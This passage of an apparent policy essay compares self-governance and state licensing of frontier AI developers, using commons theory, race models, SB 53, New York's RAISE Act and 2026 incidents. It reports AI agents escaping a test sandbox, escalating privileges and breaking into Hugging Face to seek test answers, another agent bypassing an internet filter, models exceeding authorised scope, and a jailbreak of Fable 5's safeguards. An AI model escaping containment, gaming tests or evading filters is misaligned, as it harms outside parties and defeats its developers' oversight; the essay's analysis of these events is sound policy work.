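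The enforcer's job is easier than the authority's because the herders write the terms themselves, and they know roughly how many animals the meadow can feed from using it every year. They also see one another at work and have a reason to report cheating, so the enforcer may not need to employ or supervise inspectors. Ostrom pointed out that sports leagues similarly hire monitors to enforce their own rules, and that businesses often take contract disputes to a private arbitrator because a court would cost more.

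*Reflections on the commons* describes a real case in Alanya, Turkey, where about 100 fishers competed, sometimes violently, for the best spots. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a rotation. Every September they draw lots for named fishing spots, and each day every boat moves to the next one. A fisher who sneaks into a good spot will meet the person whose turn it is, because that person has got up early to use it. The fishers have dealt with the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

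Ostrom didn't think such contracts would always work. The herders may misjudge the meadow, stop watching one another, or hire an enforcer who cannot keep his promise. Adding a third participant can also change the result. In a note, Ostrom cites a model by Okada and Kleimt in which any two or three people can sign a contract that an outsider enforces free of charge. Two people may use it, but three will not, presumably because each would rather stay out while the other two restrain themselves.

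### How much of this holds among AI developers

The fee is the easiest condition to meet. Even if an inspectorate cost $200 million a year, five developers could fund it for $40 million each, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Getting every developer to agree is harder. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. It also has no Chinese signatory. A developer that stays out keeps its full incentive to cut corners and benefits from the others' caution.

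Developers are also less alike than the two herders. An equal split is the obvious bargain between equals, but a company with a six-month lead loses more from a shared pause than one trying to catch up. The follower might sign an agreement that the leader would veto, and there is no natural formula for compensating the leader.

The comparison with the meadow is weakest on visibility. A herder can count his neighbour's cattle, but a developer usually learns what a rival has built only when the rival releases it, and may never learn which safeguards the rival skipped. Competition makes this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make it much harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

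Choosing a rule that is easy to check could help. Ostrom found that opening and closing dates for a pasture are much easier to enforce than a quota for each user, because anyone who sees animals there out of season knows their owner is breaking the rule. For AI, a ban on training runs above a certain size before an agreed date would be easier to check than a duty to take adequate precautions. Large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, although a rival still couldn't tell from outside what the chips were computing.

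Even if all these conditions held, the developers might agree on too low a standard. Overgrazing mainly hurts the herders themselves, so they have good reason to choose a sensible limit. AI developers have less reason, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

### A race for one prize

So far the gain from cheating has been a fixed number, but in a race it depends on the number of rivals and how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this.

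In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

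Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. As more teams join, each is less likely to win at its current level of safety, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

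Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, values chosen only for illustration, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more to winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

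Information is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, so in a close race it has to drop most of its precautions. In this model, the safest case is always the one where no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Private knowledge, where each team knows only its own skill, can be safer than public knowledge, but the order can reverse when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

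Ostrom's contract, by contrast, works best when users can see one another, because herders who learn whether a neighbour is keeping an agreement can act on it. The teams in the race choose once, at the same time, and cannot punish or respond to a rival's choice, so knowledge can only help them decide how much risk to take. An inspector might therefore tell rivals whether a developer kept its safeguards without telling them how capable its new model is. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an unusually strict safeguard suggests an unusually capable model.

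The race model is also much simpler than the real industry, where several companies sell models at once and release new ones every few months, so its percentages aren't forecasts. But the incentives it describes are plausible, and the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states a similar result.

### When developers would suffer too

A catastrophe would hurt developers too, so they might be careful even without enforcement. How much this helps depends on whom a developer can protect by holding back.

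In *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, the setback falls only on the unsafe developer and becomes more likely each time that developer ignores safety. The setback works like a fine, and if it is likely and large enough, no regulator is needed. Harm that everyone shares gives weaker protection. Armstrong and colleagues had already included shared harm, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, because a disaster in their model leaves every team with 0, and the teams cut corners anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that players will race however large the catastrophe is, because it hurts both the first mover and the second and so cancels out when a player compares the two positions.

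That cancellation is complete only if a player's own restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. Take Ostrom's payoffs again and suppose that when either developer skips a safeguard, both face an expected loss of 1.5 units from a possible disaster, and that a second developer skipping it makes the danger no worse. One developer's payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival skips it |
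|---|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard | 10 | −2.5 |
| Skip it | 9.5 | −1.5 |

Each developer now does better to keep the safeguard if its rival keeps it, and to skip it if its rival skips it. This is a coordination problem, also known as an assurance game. A developer will keep the safeguard if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same.

Small changes to the expected loss produce a different game. If the loss is only 0.5, each developer does better by skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does, as in the original dilemma. If each developer that skips adds 1.5 to the expected loss, so that the loss doubles when both skip, keeping the safeguard is always better and enforcement is unnecessary.

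Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

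One of their numerical examples lies in that middle range. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up, but the rival will keep racing regardless. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows and 0.3448 if it races. This difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would prefer that neither raced.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this middle range. If a firm can spend some time building a more capable model before anyone notices, it gains a lead that its rival reacts too late to remove. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. These outside assessors work within a company for a period, with access close to an employee's. But when the risk to the firms is low enough, they won't slow down, however open they are.

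Gan's model gives less reason for hope about what developers will do on their own. Each of three labs bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and has a better chance of a commercial prize if it arrives early. Racing labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing goes into making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan offers them as an illustration, not an estimate, and other inputs would change the gap between racing and following a common rule.

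Writers on AI races therefore disagree about which game the developers, or their governments, are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing is too risky to be in a racer's own interest. Which game they are playing affects the choice between audit and licensing. In a coordination problem, an auditor with no power to stop anything could still change the outcome. In the example above, a credible report that raised a developer's confidence in its rival from 50 to 80 percent would lead it to keep the safeguard. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report would change the decision only if it led to a large enough penalty.

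The developers' public statements don't settle whether they face a coordination problem or a dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development, other leaders of American AI firms soon voiced support. Executives in a coordination problem would say this sincerely, but executives in a dilemma could say it too, since they would give up nothing by saying it and might persuade a rival to slow down. A developer would provide better evidence by letting evaluators in and allowing its rivals to see what they found about its safeguards, because a company that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to refuse.

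## How developers govern themselves, and where that fails

Several large AI developers had written their own safety rules before any state required it. These safety frameworks list the capabilities the developers consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature called the frameworks an industry best practice, but said that some developers reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

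### From a framework to a decision

A framework starts with thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. Where the company sets these thresholds therefore also determines how early the safeguards begin.

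The developer then tests the model against the threshold. Suppose a developer will call a model dangerous once it completes half of a set of expert hacking tasks, and a checkpoint completes 40 percent. The model may really be below the threshold, or the testers may have given it poor tools and better ones would bring it to 60 percent. To find out what a model can do at its worst, testers often switch off the filters that normally make it refuse. That makes the result more accurate but the test more dangerous.

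Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's safety and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The executives who decide are also responsible for launch dates and revenue. The developer later discloses what it did, usually in a system card, a report published with the model. Readers rarely learn which tests the company left out of the report or how close the decision was.

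A dangerous model can get through at any of these steps. Suppose the thresholds cover 90 percent of dangerous models, the tests detect 80 percent of those, and managers act on 80 percent of the detections. The developer then fails to stop about 42 percent of dangerous models. Even with perfect tests, it would fail to stop 28 percent, because some dangers would lie outside the thresholds and managers would overrule some results.

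### What holds a developer to its word

A developer can lose customers and goodwill after a public failure. But customers judge a model mainly by using it, and they can't see how the company isolates its test machines. Caution can also be good advertising. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, a Business Insider journalist offered the cynical reading that the company could call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for holding them back (recounted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

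Employees see far more than customers do, and they can resign or speak out. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked Washington for a way to slow the AI race, according to The Next Web. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Contractors lost that protection while the bill was going through, according to a California Legislature analysis. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. Many employees also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to want the next model released on time.

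Courts can make a developer pay after harm occurs. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harms they attributed to its chatbot when California sued it in November over how it trains and tests models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawsuits work best when victims know who harmed them, so they are less suited to near misses inside a company, which have no victims.

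Rivals can strengthen or weaken a developer's self-governance. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the July breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, so one company's openness may make it harder for the rest to stay silent. But a developer has more to lose by stopping if a rival keeps training. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

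### California and New York make the promises binding

SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, let large developers write their own safety frameworks but require them to follow what they write. A framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds, reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of internal use. Neither law sets the thresholds or requires state approval before a training run.

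The laws differ in how quickly the state learns of problems and what it can do next. The table draws on the California statute and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
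| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| That body's power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's legislature cut its maximum fine from $10 million, and New York's cut its own from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

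The New York office may therefore matter more than the fines. Large developers must file a statement with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and share its running costs. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. If officials read these documents critically and write rules based on what they find, New York could set part of the standard itself.

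Laws of this kind give developers a reason to write vague rules, because strict and precise ones are easier to break. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI called this a misreading, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model (Fortune, 2026). If courts accept explanations like this, a developer can wait until a commitment becomes inconvenient to decide what it means.

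A developer can also change its promise openly. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework with a justification, which nobody has to accept. Critics can at least compare the old and new texts, which is harder when a company quietly ignores a rule it never wrote down.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July breach began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, for which the company had turned off their safety filters. The models worked as agents, using tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had confined them to an isolated environment whose one link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents escaped through a flaw in that service, gained wider privileges, and moved from machine to machine until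 they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. This late discovery weakens the case for self-governance more than the escape does, because the main reason to trust developers to supervise themselves is that they know what is happening on their own machines, and OpenAI did not. Any tester, including a state agency, could have overlooked the unknown software flaw that allowed the escape.

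SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED. Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, with catastrophic harm defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The other kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED read this exception as covering OpenAI's test. The exception seems narrower than that, because a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. Even if the exception didn't apply, the state would have to show both the deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

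OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. An expert cited by Fortune (2026) thought the change might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That is quite possible, but the law has a gap regardless of who benefits from closing it.

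### Pauses, and a promise withdrawn

OpenAI also stopped some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

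Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations after its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It also paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

No law required these pauses, so companies in a race do sometimes stop voluntarily. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, because internal tests prompted it before the model's public release. The other pauses came after an agent had already escaped or broken in somewhere, and all of them came while politicians and journalists were watching closely.

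A calculation with invented numbers suggests why the timing matters. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $200 million and lowers the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. The incident would do $50 billion of harm, so the pause is worth $1 billion to society. The developer expects to bear 5 percent of the harm, so the pause is worth only $50 million to it, and it keeps training. Then a smaller incident makes the news. If the developer now expects a serious incident to cost it $15 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation, the same pause is worth $300 million to it, and it pauses even though the danger hasn't changed.

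Developers weakened their promises in the same year. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. There is a serious argument for this, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is when the leader drops most of its precautions.

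The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. In 2026, some developers paused more than before, even though they had weakened their commitments to do so. A pause that nobody promised still reduces danger, but rivals can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down.

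### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach and its wider testing practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about other incidents, after admitting that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

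No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 comes from the company's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed attacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it.

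Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses generally. If he wins, a developer's public assurances about safety will carry legal weight, even in a blog post. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but the other remedies matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works.

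A suit like this could discourage developers from disclosing problems. OpenAI counted its losses of control and reported the number to the state, and that number became one of the main points against it. A rival that had never counted would have had nothing to hand over. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making every developer monitor its agents and report what it finds, so that honest companies are not the only ones with records that can be used against them.

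Enforcement also depends on an official's willingness to act against an important local industry. Venture capital for AI helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Bonta still sued, but if a future attorney general chose not to act, nobody else could impose a fine under SB 53 for breaking a safety framework.

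### The White House Accord

The six signatories of the White House Accord promised the federal government that they would each set up a board committee to oversee the work, in addition to the safety controls and audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. He also said he would name someone to oversee it. That person will not be able to penalize a company that hires an undemanding auditor or lets its board committee lapse.

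The accord has still had some effect. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to its models and training and linked the decision to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI was under intense political pressure by then, so it might have agreed without the accord. A better test will come when that pressure fades and an assessor asks for something the company doesn't want to give.

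### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

American chemical companies faced a similar loss of public trust after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 their trade association launched Responsible Care in the United States, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with their neighbours. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real punishment for members who ignored the codes.

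King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the members became cleaner. They used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering more than 3,000 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Because large plants naturally release more than small ones, they estimated each plant's expected releases from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

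Membership attracted companies that wanted a better reputation, and a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing much to earn it. The herders had the same problem without a fine. Even so, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. But in a companion paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they estimated that it raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

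One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers should do better at preventing agents from damaging their own systems than at preventing harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

American nuclear operators did much better. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades but reveals them at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives,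 so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after the accident. The commission also backed up INPO's criticism with its power to shut plants down. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania did little in response to years of criticism from INPO. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for change, and the top executives left. The industry's own insurer added to the pressure by requiring utilities to belong to INPO to get cover.

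AI developers could copy the inspections and the private ranking fairly easily, but the conditions that made them work would be harder to copy. Most nuclear utilities sold power in separate territories, so they lost very little by showing another utility how to run a reactor. A developer who inspected a competitor's training run would learn things worth billions. No US agency can shut down a frontier developer's training the way the commission shut down Peach Bottom, and developers can train without insurance. An AI version of INPO would therefore start out more like Responsible Care. The New York office could change that if it gained real power over developers, and a formal body under state supervision would go further.

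### How good is the case for self-governance?

The best argument for self-governance is that developers know more than anyone else about their models and can act on that knowledge at once. The engineers who built a model can often tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one before an outsider has obtained the logs. A developer can halt a run the same afternoon and restart it when the fault is fixed, without anyone's permission. This should make false stops fewer and shorter. OpenAI (2025) stressed the harm of delay in an August 2025 letter to California, asking readers to imagine the Space Race under rules that held back rapid innovation.

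The 2026 record supports the argument about speed better than the argument about knowledge. OpenAI stopped the September run itself, but in July it learned what its own agents had done from the company they attacked. Developers have the best access to information, but they have to pay people to examine it, and those people compete for money and computing with the teams building the next model. Developers can also withhold what they know. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI knew of dozens of incidents and would not give the state the details.

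The pauses also suggest that a short stop disrupts developers less than they had implied. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August and still began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This is only one case, and the delay may have hurt later models in ways that outsiders can't see. But if a two-week stop causes little disruption when the developer orders it, it should also cause fairly little when an agency does, provided that the agency can decide within two weeks. The advantage of self-governance is then how much faster and better the developer decides.

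How much that is worth depends on how many dangers developers miss. In the earlier invented comparison, developers missed 60 percent of dangerous runs, and the break-even harm, above which licensing is worth having, was about $37 billion. If peer inspections backed by a regulator cut the share missed to 45 percent at no extra cost, the break-even harm would rise to about $74 billion. If developers left to themselves missed 80 percent, it would fall to about $22 billion.

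## How licensing works, and what its errors cost

Licensing adds a state agency as a second decision-maker, so a dangerous run goes ahead only if a developer proposes it and the agency fails to stop it. But the agency will also hold up some safe runs, and nobody knows how often, because neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a frontier model. Published proposals describe how a licensing system might work, and in June 2026 the US government held back two finished models in ways that came close to licensing.

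### From application to decision

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided AI development into three stages that a government could license: assembling the chips, training the model and releasing it. Microsoft, for example, might need a licence for a data centre, while OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A single licence with conditions at each stage could replace these separate licences. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, wanted some requirements at all three stages.

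A licensing law first has to define who must apply, and any threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it. Suppose training a model with more than 10^26 operations requires a licence, and a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10^26. It could stop at 0.95 × 10^26, call the model finished, and later resume training it as a new project. The law can prevent this by counting all the training a model has ever had, but the agency then has to trace each model's history.

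Applying also costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. An application that cost $20 million would add 2 percent to a $1 billion training run and 20 percent to a $100 million one. Smith warned that complicated rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Established developers may therefore support licensing partly because it hinders their rivals, which is a reason to check who wrote the requirements.

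The applicant then files its evidence, which before training can cover only its plan, security, results from smaller models and intended tests. A sensible licence would therefore come in stages, with permission to start, a review at agreed checkpoints and another decision before the developer uses the model internally. Smith wanted tests at regular intervals during training, but he also said the science of AI evaluation was very much in its infancy.

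That immaturity makes it hard to set a standard. An agency could require particular tests and safeguards, which are easy to check but may be out of date within a year. Or it could require the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This allows for new methods but leaves far more to the reviewer's judgement, so two competent reviewers might reach opposite decisions on the same run.

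A licensing agency would also need staff to review applications. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) notes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly to private companies, which pay more than universities can. A licensing agency would have to compete with those companies for staff.

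A shortage of reviewers can quickly cause long delays, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agency has four teams, and each review takes six weeks, so it can make about 35 decisions a year. Developers want to do 20 covered runs a year, and each run needs separate approvals to start, to pass a checkpoint and to put the model into internal use, so the agency has 60 decisions to make. The backlog grows by about 25 decisions a year, and after one year a new applicant waits almost nine months.

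A legal deadline only changes which mistake the agency makes. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the backlog becomes false stops, and if it counts as approval, about 42 percent of applications are approved unread. In the earlier cost example, licensing missed 30 percent of dangerous runs and self-governance missed 60 percent. If the unread applications are no safer than they would be under self-governance, licensing misses about 43 percent of dangerous runs.

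### After the licence is granted

An approval would usually carry conditions, such as isolating the machines used for hacking tests or limiting which employees may use the model. Developers change their training code and tools constantly, so a condition written in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June. Inspectors need access to the current system and enough skill to recognise a change that matters.

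A licensing agency's staff will probably learn much of what they know about a model from its developer. When CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Anthropic has promised government evaluators help from its own technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. This help is sensible and perhaps unavoidable, but it means that the agency learns about a model from people who want it approved, which could lead to regulatory capture even without bribery.

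Pressure can come from politicians too. Officials recently asked the federal testing centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear the office could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on models, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening.

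If a developer breaks a condition or a checkpoint shows something alarming, the agency can withdraw the licence. Officials may hesitate to use so severe a penalty, as with the suspensions discussed earlier. A suspension limited to one training run or one internal use would be easier to impose and would do less harm if the agency were wrong.

A developer needs a way to appeal the agency's decisions, and an appeal is worth little unless the agency gives written reasons. Appeals also need to be fast, because a court case can easily outlast the period in which a model is among the best. Amuse on X, a conservative commentary newsletter, points out that a stop order can put a small company out of business before its case closes, because investors leave and engineers take other jobs. A quick first review by an independent panel would help, but the panel would need its own technical experts, and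 the agency would already be short of them.

### Two models held back in June 2026

The nearest American case to licensing began with an executive order that expressly avoided it. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines the covered models by a classified test of their hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold. Developers may also work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a model early.

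An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order set the limit at 30 days. Its disclaimer of licensing restricts what officials can do under the order but doesn't reduce their powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

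Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, meant for a small group of security partners. On the evening of 12 June, the company received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

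According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By phrasing requests in a certain way, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

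The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. The Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So for 18 days the United States required a licence for a frontier model under export law.

Two White House offices informally asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further.

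| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A binding export-control order | A request |
| Reason | A reported way round the safeguards | Security concerns while officials were still designing a testing framework |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 approved companies at first |
| How long | 18 days of controls | 13 days of limited access |

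The 13-day figure is an overestimate of the delay that the government caused. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the full launch, according to Fortune (2026), so it might have waited for much of that time anyway. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limited preview, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

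Fable 5 looks more like a false stop, if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders can test its claim that other models could do the same work, because several of those models were on public sale. Some of the harm from the stop also remains, since the new filter still gets in the way of ordinary programmers.

Neither intervention stopped a training run. The only part of either that dealt with internal use was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, and nationality is a poor predictor of who might misuse a model or fail to control it.

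### Permission without published criteria

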